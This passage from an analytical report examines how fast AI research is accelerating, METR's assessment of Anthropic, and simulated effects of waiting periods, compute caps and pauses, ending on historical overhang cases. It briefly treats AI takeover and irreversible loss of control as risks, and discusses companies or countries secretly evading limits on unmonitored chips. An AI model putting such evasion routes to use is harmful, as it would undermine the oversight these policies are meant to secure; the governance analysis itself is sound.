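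They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The gains from most of the smaller improvements did not grow with scale. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data, also helped more at larger scales, according to a mathematical analysis.

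Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer and the change in how compute was divided made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from a couple of inventions that became more valuable as companies used more compute.

If so, a limit on training compute also slows algorithmic progress immediately, without first having to slow research. A freeze would then slow progress more than the growth equations suggest. The rate of algorithmic progress would also depend on the algorithm used as a baseline. If compute grew and nobody invented anything, efficiency would keep rising relative to an LSTM but stay constant relative to the Transformer.

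The study extrapolates a very long way, from scaling experiments on Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to frontier models with many billions. The reconstruction also falls well short of 22,000-fold, although Whitfill has argued that the original figure may be about ten times too high, which would remove the gap. The study covers pretraining up to 2023, so it can't show whether more recent gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale in the same way.

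### Measuring help from AI

Companies can count their chips and staff, but help from AI has no natural unit, so the simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much it helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. In answer to identically worded questions about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

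METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of its earlier research, which found gaps between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

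In a July note, METR (2026) also considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply for a researcher's total productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula gives a multiplier of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other versions of the formula give between 2.3 and 2.9. These estimates could be too low because they leave out any help with work other than coding, or too high because AI-written code may be more verbose than the code it replaced.

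Researchers disagree about how much a company's overall progress would speed up if its staff worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, making staff roughly 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that people working 40 times faster would much more than double progress. Part of the difficulty is that one researcher working 40 times faster is worth more than 40 researchers, because many research steps must be done in sequence. An elasticity that measures the effect of adding researchers in parallel therefore understates the value of speed.

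AI could also help by choosing better experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts. Better taste gets more progress out of each unit of experiment compute, so it would weaken a compute cap in a way that extra coding wouldn't. The paper adds this effect to an existing economic model, in which progress sustains itself if a rise of one ECI point increases research effort by more than 0.154. Reported uplift without taste gives only about 0.09. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment, progress would instead sustain itself if the return to researcher quality exceeded about 0.21. Existing estimates of this return run from 0.15 to 0.3, so they don't settle whether it would.

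### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it starts from how quickly the models improved. METR estimates that the company's current pace on well-specified tasks is double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration. METR put it at 1.9-fold, while Anthropic's documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7-fold on the same kind of index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

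Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd had listed several possible reasons for a jump in Anthropic's scores in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The company might have been catching up with rivals, or have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Training might also have taught the models general skills that help on many benchmarks at once. Todd included AI help for researchers too, though he doubted it at the time. METR ruled out training compute as the cause and guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI, in a passage quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion. It also thinks that other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

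If the 80 percent figure is right, a company in Anthropic's position that gave up all AI help would drop from twice its old pace to about 1.2 times, losing 40 percent of its current speed (arithmetic). A waiting period would slow it less, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

The doubling is also hard to reconcile with the low elasticities for labour. In the earlier worked example, training compute supplied more than half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute didn't grow any faster and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra progress, AI help must have made algorithms improve about 2.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. With an elasticity of 0.15, twelve times the labour would raise research effort by only 45 percent. Raising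 it 2.8 times would require an elasticity of about 0.42.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But if staff overstated their gains, the puzzle gets worse. A true gain of three times would need an elasticity of 0.95. Either labour matters much more than the AI Futures Project's figure for parallel coders suggests, perhaps because AI also makes people faster and improves their choices, or the acceleration is smaller than it looks. (All of this is arithmetic, and assumes that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute.)

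There are reasons to suspect the second explanation. METR acknowledges that its index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI training works best, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found something similar in an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hadn't targeted. However, METR also notes that further automation could already be pushing the pace above its estimate.

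Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic's redactions extend to METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Members of the team disagreed even with full access, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

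ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that a precise account of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The company's own publications are not a good substitute. According to KSL, METR compared them with the internal data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

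### The case for diminishing returns

In a September guest post for Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI was not about to set off an explosion in AI research. He cited OpenAI data in which AI automated only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed up further research by less, and further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. In a later post he added that large groups of AI agents achieve less than many people believe, which is consistent with the low elasticity for parallel labour.

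Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's findings, published two months later, count against this for Anthropic. Their evidence includes models that finished training between July and October, which Naam couldn't have seen. The findings don't refute his argument about diminishing returns. METR was told that Anthropic's models still work mainly as assistants, which is consistent with his point about short pieces of research.

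The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but they find that each unit of progress now takes more research spending. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth equation, this means β is above zero.

A positive β is consistent with METR's findings. Progress can double even while ideas get harder to find if research effort rises fast enough, and AI help may have raised it fast enough at Anthropic for a year. The disagreement is about what happens next, which depends on whether AI help keeps improving faster than ideas get harder to find. METR saw no strong diminishing returns inside Anthropic, but a year of rapid growth is a short record to judge from.

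Research spending is also an imperfect measure of how hard new ideas are to find, because it rises when a company competes for scarce staff or trains larger models.

### How far the estimates can stretch

The choice between the published elasticities matters a lot for the tenfold cuts in compute that some proposals involve, but hardly at all for small cuts.

| Elasticity of research effort with respect to compute | Basis | Slowdown in algorithmic progress after halving compute | After a tenfold cut |
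|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys | 24% | 2.5 times slower |
| 0.50 | Assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | 29% | 3.2 times slower |
| 0.78 | Rough estimate for fully automated research | 42% | 6 times slower |
| 1 | Proportional assumption | 50% | 10 times slower |

(Arithmetic; immediate effects, before ideas become easier to find than they would have been.)

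Even these figures depend on the elasticity staying the same however large the cut. A company that lost a fifth of its chips would presumably drop its least promising experiments. A company that lost nine-tenths would have to drop good ones too, and might no longer be able to test ideas at a useful scale. Neither the spending data nor the interviews and surveys can show how large a cut would have to be to do this. The spending data come from a decade in which the companies were buying more and more compute, and the respondents had never worked under such a cut.

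Controlled experiments would help, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure how well compute and labour replace each other. METR's experience suggests that trials of AI help are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its experiment on software developers was systematically missing the tasks where the developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the heaviest AI users. Its estimate of the productivity gain was therefore probably too low, and METR expected the problem to grow as AI improved. A trial that randomly gave some research teams less compute might avoid this, but the AI company running it would have to accept slower work from those teams while its rivals continued at full speed.

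## Simulations of pauses, compute caps and waiting periods

Without such trials, forecasters simulate safety measures. Most of the published figures come from the AI Futures Project, which runs its model of AI development with and without a policy and compares the dates at which AI reaches each milestone.

### How a policy becomes a delay

The AI Futures Model tracks human researchers, help from AI, experiment compute and training compute. It repeats one cycle of calculations:

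1. Human and AI coding labour combine with experiment compute to set how many experiments a company can run.
2. The research taste of the people and AI systems involved determines how much research effort those experiments amount to.
3. Research effort improves algorithms, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which determines how capable the newest model is.
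5. A more capable model automates more of the coding and has better taste, which raises the results of the first two steps.

A policy changes this cycle at one or more points. A cap on research compute reduces experiments in the first step and training in the fourth, while a training delay affects only the fourth. During a waiting period, an older model does the work in the fifth step, so the company uses less capable AI help than it otherwise could, even though the newest model's capabilities are unchanged.

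The forecasters don't know the right values for most parameters, so they give each one a probability distribution, draw many sets of values and run the model on each set. A median delay of two months means the delay was longer in half of the runs and shorter in the other half.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, in a passage that Lifland quotes. At one end, companies have for years used AI models to write code for filtering data. At the other end, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and considers it too dangerous for any company to do.

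Amodei uses the waiting period to distinguish between the two, and a government agency could extend it well beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. He still opposes a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also made two commitments of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and may lengthen this wait over time. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards. If it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then, it will wait longer. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario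 Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compares the 14-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Lifland published the AI Futures Project's projections for these measures the next day.

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
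| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately |

Under the proportional assumption, each measure would cause a delay equal to its own length. The waiting periods delay SAR by close to their length, but TED-AI by up to about twice their length. The pretraining delay slows progress by only 5 to 7 percent of its length (calculated).

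A waiting period costs time again with every new generation of models. Suppose that each generation makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers work with the old model and get through only seven days' worth of the work that they could have done with the new one. Each generation therefore costs them seven days. A milestone two generations away arrives 14 days late, and a milestone four generations away arrives 28 days late. The loss depends on how much each generation speeds up research. If the gain were only 10 percent, a 14-day wait would cost little more than a day per generation. (All of this is arithmetic from an invented case, and real generations don't arrive so regularly.)

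The 126-day delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait fits this pattern, since that milestone lies beyond TED-AI.

During a pretraining delay, by contrast, researchers keep experimenting with help from existing models, so the postponed run starts with better algorithms than it would have had in November. The missed training also matters less over time, because later training is much larger. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grows about 17-fold a year. If a model's capability depends on all the training the company has accumulated, measured in effective compute, six missed weeks leave a gap equal to 39 percent of the total when the delay began. A year later the total is 17 times larger, so the gap is only about 2 percent of it, and the company makes that up in roughly three days. This calculation leaves out help from AI.

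Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates how much the pretraining delay slows progress. One possible reason is that the model uses a smoothly growing total, while a real base model arrives all at once and developers can't begin the later stages of training until they have it.

### What the projections take for granted

The 60- to 90-day projection assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls both assumptions generous. Amodei's text covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in small steps could argue that none of them qualified. The delay would then be shorter than projected. Lifland also warns that the medians come from wide distributions. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

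The projections also assume that companies comply. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. It also points out that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock market filing of 26 October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights better. This gives some independent reason to believe in the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

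Checking that a company is observing a waiting period would require outsiders to know what its chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before internal use.

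### Compute caps compared with waiting periods

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They call the estimate rough. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

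The group compares the two kinds of measure directly in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), which Lifland and Dean posted under their usernames. Under a deployment lag, a company may use a model for AI research only if it is at least a set number of months old, or is no more capable than one that is. The post also considers a freeze, which bars any model above a set capability level from AI research. It responds to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who would rather block internal use of new models than reallocate compute.

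They think caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows a company from the first day because it takes chips away from capability research. A lag has no effect until the company has a model good enough that going without it slows research, but the effect grows as AI does more of the research. Leaving politics aside, they would combine caps and lags. They consider the two close enough in value that if one is much easier to achieve, advocates should push for that one.

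The comparison depends on how strongly AI help speeds up research. The model used by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out AI help, so a waiting period of any length would have no effect in it. METR's evidence that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that a waiting period would now have some effect.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project's examples include a lag of nine months, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. Another example reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Lifland and colleagues called their August proposals tentative and said they had spent most of a week working them out.

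### Why an early pause may add little useful time

A delay is most valuable when people can use the extra time well. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero uses "critical window" for the range of capabilities where preparation does the most good. For misalignment, this window is just below the level at which models become dangerous. Models in the window are similar enough to dangerous ones for experiments on them to be informative, and they can do much of the safety research themselves.

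A six-month pause that ends before AI reaches this window doesn't add any time inside it, and may even shorten that time. If developers are still drawing on the overhang from the pause when they reach the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without a pause. The effect fades if the window is far enough away for them to use up the overhang first.

Calero therefore recommends a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts throughout it. Nobody will know exactly where the window lies, so governments should be able to tighten or loosen the restriction as they learn more. Calero proposes capping compute for AI research and taxing its use below the cap. The tax would let the most valuable research continue, but its effect would weaken as AI became more profitable and companies grew willing to pay more. A cap doesn't weaken in this way, but a growing overhang makes it cheaper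 to exceed the permitted capability level, so more companies and countries can do so, and they gain more if they do.

Calero illustrates these effects with sketched curves that have no estimated parameters, and isn't certain that a slowdown is desirable. The argument also counts only the preparation time a pause adds. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly because he hopes a pause would show China that the United States is serious and buy time to negotiate an international slowdown. A pause could do this even if companies later made up all the lost time.

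### Starting a year late with a quarter of the research share

The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University gives these arguments an explicit mathematical form in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His model covers the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to TED-AI. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 according to

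rate of progress = φ(F) × (compute for capability research)^½

The function φ represents help from AI. It rises tenfold over the period, so a company with the same compute does research ten times as fast by the end. The exponent is one half, the elasticity Gan assumes. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

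Suppose the company stops capability research for the first year. When it starts again, it has four times as many chips, so it can match its original research compute with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. As compute continues to grow, an eighth of the total always equals half of the total a year earlier. With that share, the company passes every milestone exactly 12 months late. Gan calls this a replay. The result doesn't depend on the elasticity, because research compute at each stage is the same as it would have been without the pause.

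The replay frees three-eighths of the company's compute. If all of it went to safety research, safety's share would rise from 5 percent to 42.5 percent (arithmetic) without reducing the compute used to serve customers.

The delay lasts a full year only because the company limits the share of its compute used for research. If it went back to using half, its larger stock of chips would let it complete the whole takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. A 12-month pause would then delay TED-AI by only about five months (arithmetic from Gan's equation). This matches Calero's warning, since the company would also spend less time at every capability level. By the same calculation, a six-week halt to all capability research at the start of the takeoff would delay TED-AI by about 15 days, compared with the two to three days that Lifland projects when only pretraining stops.

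The equation also allows a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate that a compute cap would cause a one-year delay. Their invented company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share by more than three-quarters, to 15 percent, when the takeoff begins would lengthen the takeoff by only about 50 percent, from 18 months to about 27. An earlier cap could cause a longer delay, but never more than 12.6 months, because compute would grow enough in that time to offset the cut (arithmetic). Their estimate is therefore close to the maximum that this model allows.

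All of these results assume that a company gets new chips at the same rate whatever it does. That might hold for a company that stopped research for a year but kept serving customers. Some of the policies Gan studies would restrict service to customers more, and a company that earned nothing for a year would struggle to pay for four times as many chips.

### What the extra time buys

In Gan's model, the risk is the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and safety research produces knowledge that lowers this risk for every later AI model. Part of the risk comes from having an AI model in use and builds up every month. The rest comes from creating a more capable one and depends on the size of the step, not how long it takes. A pause removes only the second part while it lasts, so it is justified only if safety research achieves enough during the extra months.

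When a company puts all its compute into safety research, the monthly risk at any given capability level halves every 2.9 months. A year of this would cut the monthly risk by a factor of about 17, or about 4 if safety research were half as productive. If the research produced nothing, the year would only add to the risk (arithmetic).

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan inferred a value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of strict safety checks would lower the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff from 75 percent to about 40 percent. That judgement rests on the assumption that safety research works, so the model's results can't be used to confirm it. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than a few years ago, but Gan notes that this doesn't give regulators a number they could use.

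More safety compute also doesn't produce proportionally more safety knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper built on the same takeoff model, assumes in its calibration that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Under those assumptions, raising the share from 5 to 42.5 percent would roughly double the speed of learning (our calculation).

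*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses this model to test whether a government could keep two promises at once. The first is to hold monthly risk below a ceiling close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent. The second is to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival would have caught up by then. Without protection, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling. Even if all compute went to safety research, learning enough would take at least 17.2 months, and the whole development period can last at most 30. No policy can therefore keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value. For a company that studies safety first and then replays its development, the required productivity is at most 21 percent above that minimum, or about 0.69 of the fitted value (arithmetic).

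If safety research is only just productive enough, the safest version of this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers would receive nothing of value for two years and lose 13 percent of the value over five years. At the fitted productivity, a version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research is enough, and the five-year loss is 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss from a slowdown, because the government wouldn't need to plan for such low productivity.

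### Compute growth and agreements to pause

The growing stock of chips that makes a replay possible also makes a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that agree to stop advancing AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The leader would have about that long to find out and respond.

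Both countries continue to accumulate chips during the pause, so although the gap in capability doesn't change, a secret project could close it faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. The less time there is to respond to cheating, the more monitoring the countries need to deter it. Once the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

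With these values, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it holds for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these periods. Gan's equations imply that limits on the number of chips themselves would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly, since it shrinks only because compute grows.

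The model also gives a reason to prefer compute caps to waiting periods when only one country acts. If the rival is racing, a waiting period lowers the leading country's risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world. It slows development mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up. Gan finds that reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly over the takeoff.

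These dates depend on the payoffs Gan assumed for each country. He also kept the follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks as well, the agreement may fail sooner.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

The simulations depend heavily on a few people's judgements. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had lowered a key parameter from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The parameter is the length of task that an AI must complete 80 percent of the time before the model treats coding as fully automated. Lowering it makes the later milestones arrive sooner, so any policy has less time to take effect before them.

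The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and its fall to 40 percent in Gan's papers all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the papers are not an independent check on those figures. Gan presents the results as an illustration and repeats the main ones in the companion paper with a takeoff twice as long.

The AI Futures Project's earlier model produced the forecasts for its scenario *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that one of the model's central assumptions had little support. The assumption, used in many runs, was that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time, so the forecast can depend more on the curve's shape than on how capable current models are.

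Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This argument supports an eventual acceleration more than it supports the 10 percent figure.

The model used for the policy simulations replaced the earlier one in December 2025. At first it projected full automation of coding several years later than the earlier model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Waiting periods slow progress only to the extent that newer models would have helped with the research, so the projections for Amodei's proposal depend most on this assumed speedup, which the group has already revised by a large amount.

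Another critic of *AI 2027* expected several companies to release steadily better models, with no dramatic difference between one generation and the next. The scenario's defenders conceded that its timelines had been somewhat too aggressive, but maintained that events would look much the same if they came in 2029 or 2032. If the critic is right about the small steps, each new model adds less to research speed, and a waiting period slows progress less than the medians suggest.

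Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group that built the model was calling for a delay of superintelligence until 2040. The group's published figures suit that position, because they make Anthropic's voluntary measures look weak and the group's own compute cap look strong. But most of the difference has a good reason, because Anthropic's measures are short and don't restrict research compute. Lifland also acknowledged, against the group's own case, that the model probably understates the pretraining delay.

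The 14-day experiment at Anthropic is unlikely to show whether the projections are right. The predicted delay to full automation of AI research is about two weeks, and forecasters can't predict the date of that milestone to within a year.

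## Past restrictions and whether progress catches up afterwards

The simulated delays depend on what happens to chips, staff and methods during a restriction, and on how quickly, once it ends, companies can use whatever has built up. Past restrictions on other technologies offer some evidence on both points. None closely resembles a pause in AI development, but for several, researchers have estimated what would have happened without the restriction.

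### The overhang argument

Many opponents of a pause think it would replace gradual progress with sudden progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, explains their reasoning. A six-month ban on large training runs would slow research on methods slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but it wouldn't slow hardware progress. When the ban ended, every company would rush to train on the better hardware, and capabilities would jump. Developers would then have to deal with a much stronger model without having debugged the ones in between.

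The size of the jump depends on how fully companies can catch up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that resumes training soon returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so the pause delays capabilities by its full length. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two but doesn't claim to know where.

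The two cases give very different dates for a one-year pause. The table adds a case in between, in which the company keeps buying chips during the pause but makes no progress on methods. It uses the growth rates from the earlier worked example, in which training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold.

| Arrival without a pause | Full catch-up | Chips catch up, methods don't | Resumption at the old rate |
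|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 23 | Month 30 |
| Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 41 | Month 48 |

(Arithmetic, counting from the start of the pause and assuming that the company can use all its new chips at once.)

If progress catches up fully, effective compute jumps about 17-fold when the pause ends, and milestones due after that date aren't delayed. If progress resumes at the old rate, there is no jump and every milestone comes a year late, as the proportional assumption predicts. In the middle case, effective compute jumps fivefold and later milestones come about five months late, close to the delay Gan's equation gives for a company that starts a year late and then uses half its compute for research.

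The extent of catch-up also affects competition. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival and pauses for a year while the rival continues. If the company fully catches up to where it would have been without the pause, it soon regains its six-month lead, but if it only resumes at its old rate, it ends up six months behind.

To work out which case is closer to reality, AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, four-year-old methods need about 150 times as much compute for the same result (3.5⁴ ≈ 150). A large stock of chips would therefore allow full catch-up only if research on methods also continued during the pause.

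### Why companies may not catch up fully

Companies learn from each training run. AI Impacts points out that a run using 10^28 calculations would go better for a company that had completed one with 10^27 a year earlier, though it's unclear how much better. Some improvements in methods also become possible or worthwhile only at larger scales, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with size.

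A company that pauses also loses the chance to sell a better model, use it to attract investors and researchers, collect data on how people use it, and speed up its own research with it. AI Impacts thinks that these feedback loops speed up progress on balance, and that losing them therefore makes full catch-up less realistic. A frightening new capability may instead slow progress by leading governments to restrict AI or making companies more cautious.

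The overhang argument also assumes that hardware improves as fast during a pause as it would have otherwise. Jeffrey Heninger doubts this in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. If AI companies bought fewer of them, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop better ones. Heninger also expects a ban to end the hype that attracts investors and talent to a new technology. Investors might return quickly after the ban, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to return.

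These replies apply better to long bans than to short pauses. A company that stops training for six weeks still receives the chips it ordered, and few of its researchers will change careers over it. A company that keeps serving customers also has good reason to go on buying chips.

A limit on compute might even add to the overhang if researchers short of chips found more efficient methods that also worked at larger scales. AI Impacts is sceptical, since companies already benefit from better methods and have no obvious reason to leave large improvements undiscovered.

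### Whether restrictions end suddenly

An overhang has little effect if governments keep the restriction in place or relax it gradually, and companies can't evade it. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone proposing a ceiling on training compute to plan for what follows it, such as by raising the ceiling in steps or replacing it with safety evaluations.

Heninger argues that governments rarely lift a ban suddenly and completely. They have more reason to pass rules than to repeal them. When a temporary ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, stricter rules often replace it. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A year later, scientists at the Asilomar conference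 replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before the halt.

Nora Belrose, who argued against an AI pause in the 2023 debate, expects that political pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it caught up, and that governments would find it hard to lift the pause gradually. The recombinant DNA case doesn't test this prediction well, because scientists generally complied with the halt and no rival was pulling ahead.

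### Heninger's search for overhang in other technologies

To find out whether overhang is common, Heninger looked through two collections of historical data. One contains 135 series, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and the other contains 21 case studies of technologies that may have improved in sudden jumps. In total, he examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something external, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause and whether better inputs explained the growth that followed. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

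He found no good example. After many pauses, growth was no faster than before. Sudden jumps were uncommon and usually followed accelerating growth rather than a pause. He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if governments lifted the pause at all.

Progress in two technologies slowed and then sped up because of technical difficulties rather than a restriction. Progress in optical cables stalled because engineers needed to make three changes at once to move from the third generation to the fourth, and it later caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators improved slowly whenever physicists had nearly exhausted a design and quickly once they found a new one.

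The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and made little progress until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but progress stalled again just short of the old trend. Heninger gives this case little weight because nobody had a strong economic or military reason to build faster cars. If they had, someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and growth would have been smoother.

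A reader later raised the example of the US navy. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the construction of battleships, and after the treaty system collapsed in 1936, the United States built warships at great speed. Aircraft had improved in the meantime, so the new navy relied much more on aircraft carriers. Heninger found data that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the data mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and were wrong in places by about a factor of ten. He also concluded that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The United States would have built many ships during a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

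The treaty is more informative about how countries get around a restriction while it is still in force. American designers got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan eventually withdrew.

How far Heninger's negative result applies to AI depends on why overhang was so rare in his data. External events rarely pause a technology, so he had few chances to observe catch-up growth. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that most technologies advance only as fast as people do research on them, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this objection. It is the only case Heninger found where an external event caused the pause while the most important input kept improving for other reasons, and speeds then rose most of the way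 back to the old trend.

### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still study new lines with private, state or local money, but if they also received federal grants they had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

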